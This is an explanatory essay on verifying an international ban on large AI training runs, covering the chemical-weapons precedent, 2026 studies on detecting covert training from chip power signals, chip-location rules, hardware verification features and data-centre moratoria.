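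Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it wanted assurance about Germany. The most successful agreement of those years limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage alone.

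AI chips make the trade-off severe. An inspector who can see everything a chip computes may also see a company's model, its training data and what its customers typed. If an intelligence agency uses the same data centre, the inspector may see its work too. Watching from outside the chip reveals less, but researchers have still recovered the designs of AI models, and some of their parameters, from physical signals such as magnetic fields.

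### The precedent of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the nearest precedent for banning one use of a common technology. Its 193 members may not make or keep chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now used to make plastics.

The convention deals with this by defining a weapon partly by its purpose. A toxic chemical or one of its ingredients counts as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Nobody can inspect an intention, so the convention also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, or schedules:

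| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin | A country may have at most 1 tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Has some commercial uses | Plants declare from 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; routine inspections start at ten times that amount |
| 3 | Industry uses it in bulk, such as phosgene | Plants declare above 30 tonnes a year; routine inspections start above 200 tonnes |

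The thresholds in the second and third schedules determine which companies have to report and which ones inspectors may visit. They don't cap production, so a company may make as much phosgene as it can sell. MIRI's draft uses its lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in a similar way, to determine which training runs a country has to report.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check whether a plant's activities match its declaration and look for signs of chemicals from the first schedule. To protect trade secrets, they can set their instruments to report only whether a sample contains chemicals relevant to the convention. A member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

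This arrangement shows that governments can ban a weapon without banning its ingredients, and that companies will accept some inspection of ordinary business. But the system depends heavily on declarations. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

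Investigators of that attack could at least test samples for sarin. Finding sarin has almost no innocent explanation, so the convention keeps the advantage of a ban once the weapon has been made. A forbidden training run, by contrast, produces a file that its owner can copy, encrypt or store offline. Anyone who found the file would still have to show how much computation had gone into it.

Chips can also switch uses much faster than chemical plants can. Inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice before visiting a plant that makes phosgene. That works because plants make phosgene by the tonne, with tanks, pipes and deliveries that are hard to rearrange. In 120 hours, 100,000 H100 chips could complete 43 runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP and return to serving customers. Routine visits would therefore be of little use for checking a training ban unless something kept a trustworthy record of the chips'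 activity between visits.

Inspections of chemical plants and data centres also put different secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe observe that specialised military units handle chemical weapons, while the civilian chemical industry supplies much of the economy. Inspectors at a chemical plant mainly threaten trade secrets. At a data centre that serves both companies and armed forces, they could also threaten military secrets.

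### Not today, but perhaps in five years

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected the same effort to bring only limited verification.

They reached this verdict under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres matter too.
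- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of computation may produce much more capable AI.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

These assumptions include several of the difficulties that make chips hard to inspect, so the conclusion is more convincing than one that relied on a few large, open data centres. One proposed scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and connect it to a separate data centre that both sides had checked. This shared facility would run the compliance checks while protecting each side's secrets.

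Harack and colleagues don't claim that such a system exists, and their forecast depends on governments paying for it, designing it together and installing it in buildings full of valuable equipment. If algorithms keep improving at the rate in MIRI's draft, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$ in five years, which 16 H100 chips could perform in three days. By then, the verification system might work well in large data centres, but the clusters that MIRI's draft exempts could have become dangerous.

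### What monitors could detect in 2026

Several researchers tested parts of such a system in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari used nine measurements that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and taught a program to recognise training. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then improved the program to detect them.

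An operator who controls a chip might falsify its reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and made 1,610 five-second recordings. The inspector would own the sensor, so the operator could not simply send the inspector false readings.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a meter placed further away, on the power supply of a whole data centre. When many chips train one model, they alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. The detector looks for that rhythm, even if its speed varies. The researchers tested it on simulated data because they had no measurements from a real facility.

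In a fourth test, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a chip's current while it did declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. This method detects departures from the declared work rather than recognising training, so it needs no examples of cheating.

| Test | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise tested |
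|---|---|---|
| **Rahman and Tajdari** | Classified 98.2% of work correctly | Detected 43–87% |
| **Gargiulo and Kulp** | Classified 97% of work correctly | Detected 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| **Kimpson and colleagues** | Detected at least 96% of training in five-minute periods | Missed up to 73% of five-minute periods, but caught at least 87% of runs within a day |
| **Kimpson** | Flagged all undisguised training | Flagged at least 99.9% of recorded periods |

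These are good results for tools that barely existed two years earlier. The figures for disguised training in the first two rows come from tests in which the program had been given no examples of that disguise, which is the situation an inspector would face. Once Rahman and Tajdari gave their program examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

Hiding a forbidden run also takes extra computation. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the simulated data centre, the operator's best disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. But a country with a million chips and 1% of its computation unaccounted for could still complete about 150 forbidden runs a year, down from 300 without the disguise.

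### Too many alarms

A small error rate produces many false alarms when there are many chips. Rahman and Tajdari's program flagged 98.9% of real training, but it also wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for training. If inspectors applied the program once to every chip, they would correctly flag about 989 and wrongly flag about 30,600. Only about 3% of the flagged chips would be training.

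Inspectors could do much better than this by watching for longer and looking for groups of chips that behave alike. A large run usually needs many connected chips, and the program caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips at once. Watching for longer also helped in the simulated data centre, where Kimpson and colleagues combined a day of readings and kept false alarms to about one facility in a thousand.

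Kimpson's test of declared work produced only one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was idle for all except about half an hour, so the test is weak evidence of how often a busy chip would trigger one. He also used only one chip and one small model. A commercial data centre runs many models for customers whose demands change by the minute, and inspectors would need good recordings of all that work.

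Those recordings are a weak point. In one of Kimpson's trials, part of the recordings lacked some declared work, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work. Deliberate tampering with the recordings could have a similar effect. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with known training, because a lack of alarms could mean either that the operator was honest or that the monitor had failed.

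Even a correct alarm doesn't prove a breach. Small training runs are legal under MIRI's draft, so an inspector who detects training still has to establish the run's size and starting model. The rhythm detector can also react to repetitive computing jobs other than training. Kimpson's monitor shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an honest mistake. He compares its alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which start an investigation.

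### Measuring how much computation took place

Checking a flow quota requires measuring the amount of computation, not just recognising training. Electricity seems a natural measure, since every operation uses some.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power draw is a poor constraint on hidden work. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the state of the chip, so very different amounts of work can produce the same power reading. In experiments on Nvidia's A100 chip, they ran hidden work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without exceeding the power that the declared work alone could explain. They calculated an upper limit of 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

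Inspectors could reduce the limit to 5.9%, but only if they repeated the declared work on their own chips, assumed that the hidden work was of a particular kind, and knew how fast the operator's chips had run. No method now available can establish that speed.

Even 5.9%, if it applied to a million H100 chips, would leave room to hide about $1.9 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP a year. That is nearly twice the national quota of $10^{27}$ in the earlier example, and enough for about 1,900 runs at MIRI's limit. The 5.9% figure comes from a worst case on one type of chip, so a real country might be able to hide less, but electricity meters alone could not enforce a flow quota.

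This strengthens the case for the ban over the flow quota, because a monitor can recognise training by its pattern without measuring its exact size. The monitor can also ignore most inference, provided the treaty does not count inference as part of reinforcement learning.

### What scarce chips make easier

Supporters of AI agreements have a good reply to much of this. Advanced chips are expensive, specialised and hard to make, so governments can control them more easily than chemicals or software. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible for now for a country to reproduce this complex industry, as it would have to do to get a secret supply.

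Governments could therefore follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, they could stop production at a handful of plants. Chemical weapons inspectors have no such bottleneck, since thousands of plants worldwide make chemicals that could interest them.

Better records of chips help a stock quota most, because it limits the chips themselves. But the quota still permits very large training runs, which better records don't prevent.

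Knowing where the chips are helps less with verifying a training ban. Inspectors can see which buildings to monitor, and a training run in an unknown building becomes less likely, but the chips' locations don't show what a registered chip has computed. Knowing the locations helps about as much with verifying a flow quota as with verifying a training ban.

Tracking new chips also does not locate existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI, who looked only for large sites, have located facilities housing only 15% of the world's advanced AI chips. A site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if a country tried to hide it. At the rate assumed here, a site with 10,000 could finish a forbidden run in 28 hours. Training may also not always require specialised chips, since better methods of training over slow connections could let developers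 use large numbers of consumer chips, which most proposals do not track.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites will defeat an agreement sooner than misuse of registered chips will, because inspectors who cannot tell what a known data centre is doing can always cut its power. But cutting the power would also stop the permitted work, and the treaty left the chips legal so that this work could continue.

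## Can the banned category be redrawn so that one sighting is enough?

Negotiators sometimes choose what to ban based on what other countries can detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect. The drafters of an AI agreement could similarly ban an object or building that inspectors can identify on sight, rather than banning only a computation, which leaves no mark on the chip.

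### A rule about where chips are

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains such a rule, alongside its ban on large training runs. It forbids anyone to keep a cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s outside a facility that the country has declared and opened to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit.

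This means inspectors have to check where the chips are rather than how they are used. An inspector who finds 100 H100s in an undeclared warehouse has found a breach, whether the chips were being used to train a forbidden model, being used to answer customers' questions, or sitting idle. Requiring missiles to be kept at declared bases works the same way, because a missile anywhere else is illegal.

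Chip owners would lose little legitimate use of their chips. Large data centres could stay privately owned and where they are, as long as they accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site, but they could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The number 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and reaching the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP with 16 chips would take two years. A lower number would affect more hobbyists and be harder to enforce, though Scher and colleagues think it might eventually have to fall to eight.

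Inspectors should usually be able to recognise AI chips. No sharp line separates them from other powerful processors, but current AI chips have unusually large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. An inspector might have to open a server to identify the chips inside, which is still far easier than finding out what they computed last month.

### What an undeclared cluster would prove

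Finding an undeclared cluster would prove less than finding an SS-20 did, because companies, universities and individuals own AI chips, while only governments had SS-20s. Under the draft, a start-up that forgot to register 20 chips would put its country in breach. Other governments would then have to decide whether they had found a secret state project or a clerical error.

Smuggling also makes it harder to tell who owns an undeclared cluster. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An undeclared cluster there might belong to the government, or to a company that bought smuggled chips and was afraid to admit it.

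The size of the cluster would help to settle this. Twenty H100s would need about 19 months to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, so other countries could treat them as an oversight without much risk. Ten thousand would need just over a day, and nobody could plausibly have forgotten that many.

A country could spread its chips over many sites, with 16 or fewer at each, and train one model over the internet. The draft forbids this because the chips are working together, but an inspector who visited one site would see only what looked like a legal cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the owner could deny doing anything prohibited.

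To make this harder, MIRI added a limit on fast memory to the definition. A cluster may have no more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Many newer chips have more memory. The H200, for example, is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so only nine fit under the limit. In MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each one, and at least one technician would probably tell someone about the network.

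But a run at the treaty's limit is much smaller than a frontier-scale run. If slow connections between sites did not slow training, 25 sites with 16 H100s each could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 29 days. If they halved the speed, 50 sites could do it in the same time. A government could hide 50 sites far more easily than tens of thousands. Inspectors who found one site would still have to trace its connections to the others, so a single sighting would not be enough to prove a violation.

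### Inside the monitored sites

Most AI chips would be at declared sites, where they are legal. Inspectors there would still have to tell permitted work from forbidden training, using the imperfect methods that researchers tested in 2026. But the rule would at least give inspectors a list of buildings where they could install their equipment.

Scher and colleagues suggest resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare the work their chips did, and inspectors would rerun some of it to check the declarations. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. One running chip would then prove a breach, but the site could do no useful work.

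The draft would allow less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, and rely more on automated monitoring there. This makes the treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but it also leaves the weakest inspections at the sites where a government might most want to hide a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may see the different treatment as unfair.

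### Finding the chips that already exist

The rule about place works only if somebody can find chips kept in violation of it. Under the plan in an appendix to the draft, owners would have to report their clusters, and authorities would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server companies such as Dell. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through suppliers whose records would show the purchases.

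Electricity use would reveal the largest sites. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling. A site with hundreds of thousands needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Inspectors might even visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had been converted into a data centre. But sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, too little to identify a site this way.

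Authorities could also interview the technicians who install cooling equipment, offer to buy chips, pose as smugglers, and promise asylum to whistleblowers. The appendix rates how useful each method would be for checking another country's clusters:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Registered by | Satellites | Power use | Inspections | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
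| **10,000** | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| **1,000** | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat | No | Very useful | Very useful |
| **100** | 117 days | Day 100 | No | No | Very useful | Very useful |
| **16** | 2 years | Year 2 | No | No | Somewhat | Very useful |

The deadlines closely match the time that each size of cluster needs for a forbidden run. But each deadline covers a range of sizes, so some clusters could finish a run before they are registered. Authorities might not register a cluster with 9,000 chips until day 10, and it could finish seven runs before then.

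The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. Under the appendix's timetable, clusters of 16 to 100 chips would still be turning up almost two years later. Many would be technical breaches rather than signs of cheating.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Software updates could make existing chips report their location, but owners could decline the updates and a government could probably defeat them. Sting operations would do little against a state's own project. Above all, a government could sabotage the search on its own territory, and they admit in the draft that consolidating chips may not give enough assurance against that.

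Challenge inspections are supposed to cover this case. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the draft requires the United States and China to agree on every one, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. The United States gave up suspect-site inspections in 1987 partly to keep Soviet inspectors out of its sensitive sites, and both it and China would have similar secrets to protect. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but it would not prove that the site held illegal chips.

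### Chips with built-in checks

A treaty could instead ban making or selling AI chips that lack verification features. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report their location, help show how many other chips they are connected to, or require a licence to run.

Location checks are the closest to being ready. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a cheat can delay the reply but can't speed it up. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Meters and off-switches inside the chip still need research. The paper estimates that meters would take 18 months to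 four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips.

An inspector could not see whether these features worked, and would have to test each chip. A chip that failed the test might be illegal, broken, or older than the ban. Epoch AI counts about 20 million AI chips worldwide, and for years these older, legal chips would help hide illegal ones, just as a residual force of missiles helps hide banned missiles. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips within one or two years, but only if authorities had already found the chips.

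The ban would forbid little harmless activity, since buyers could use approved chips for almost anything. The main objection is political. If chips needed a licence to run, whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's computers, which *Hardware-Level Governance* predicts many states would find unacceptable.

American politicians are already arguing over a weaker version. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" against smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*,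 2026).

But the bill might not make a compliant chip recognisable. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes a March version that accepts periodic audits at the customer's site as a security mechanism. A chip that complied through audits would be identical to one that did not comply. In mid-November negotiators were still discussing the bill as part of the annual defence legislation.

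### A ban on new data centres

Buildings are much easier to spot than features inside a chip. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed certain safeguards. It defines these centres in two ways, by use and by equipment. The definition by use would require inspectors to know what the computers are doing. Under the definition by equipment, a site counts if it exceeds 20 megawatts and either can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid cooling.

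Inspectors can check the equipment by reading plans and walking around the site, and satellite images can show the construction, so no new technology is necessary. The definition would also cover a large computing centre for climate research. Inspectors would have fewer permitted sites to distinguish from banned ones, because the law would forbid more harmless projects.

But existing data centres could keep running and could still be used for forbidden training. A new site just under 20 megawatts would escape the equipment test, so inspectors would have to find out what its computers were doing to show a violation. If each H100 needs about 1,400 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling, such a site could hold about 14,000 of them, enough to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 20 hours. The ban would slow the growth of computing power, but it would not prevent the runs that MIRI wants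 to stop.

New York's experience suggests that lawmakers will be tempted to add exemptions. On 14 July 2026 the governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for data centres "capable of using" at least 50 megawatts, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Officials can judge a site's capacity before anyone switches it on. But the order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, so officials also have to know what the computers are for. If an international ban had such exemptions, a cheat could easily claim that a banned site was being used for an exempt purpose.

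Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the state legislature had already passed a bill with a lower limit of 20 megawatts. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reported that in early December the bill's supporters were still urging Hochul to sign it. The dispute is about electricity bills and the environment more than dangerous AI, but it shows how much depends on where lawmakers set the limit.

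### Hardware that can run models but not train them

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to it. With the methods of 2025, chips running a finished model exchanged much less data. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let them run finished models but prevent large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code or customers' data, and a single fast link between racks could prove a breach.

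The fast links inside a rack are a problem because they could let a single rack reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Nvidia's GB200 rack, which joins 72 chips and has the capacity of about 180 H100s, could do so in about two months. To prevent that, the limit would have to apply inside the rack, and chip makers would have to build it into their products.

One proposal would limit connections outside an authorised group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such chip-level limits as speculative because nobody has built chips with them, but says limits on a site's external network could come sooner. It also reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. If these methods keep improving, a slow connection will no longer be good evidence that the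 chips behind it are only running models.

Slow connections would also hurt some legitimate work, since climate simulations and other scientific computing can need fast links. *Hardware-Level Governance* found no analysis of what speed would allow this work while preventing large training runs.

The approach also assumes that running existing models is safe. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously capable of substantially advancing dangerous AI research. Models have become much more capable since. If running a model became dangerous, a treaty would have to control which chips could run it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that such controls would take two to six years to develop and would probably be infeasible for models that fit on consumer hardware.

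### How much harmless activity to forbid

A broader ban is easier to verify because fewer legal things resemble the banned ones. But it also stops more harmless activity, so more companies and governments have a reason to oppose it. A ban on all new AI chips would go further than any of these proposals. Scher and colleagues considered one as a fallback in case monitoring failed, but preferred to let production continue because of the chips' benefits.

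Their treaty would still restrict research, hurt the AI industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They argue that governments should accept this because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable. Sanders also accepts the drawbacks of a broad ban. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented their bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

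Few in Congress agreed. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS, 2026). Siegel and Portuondo found that little had changed by that July (*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

Harack and colleagues would rather improve the inspectors' tools than widen the ban. They favour precise controls on chips because these disrupt permitted uses as little as possible, but they think it would take a few years of intense work before such controls could be verified at scale. Anyone who expects dangerous models sooner than that has a reason to accept a broader ban in the meantime, but people who doubt the danger have little reason to give up useful computing just to make inspections easier.

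The 16-chip rule partly avoids this choice, since people could keep using their chips for permitted work. But governments would have to let foreign inspectors monitor almost all their large collections of AI chips, including those in military data centres.
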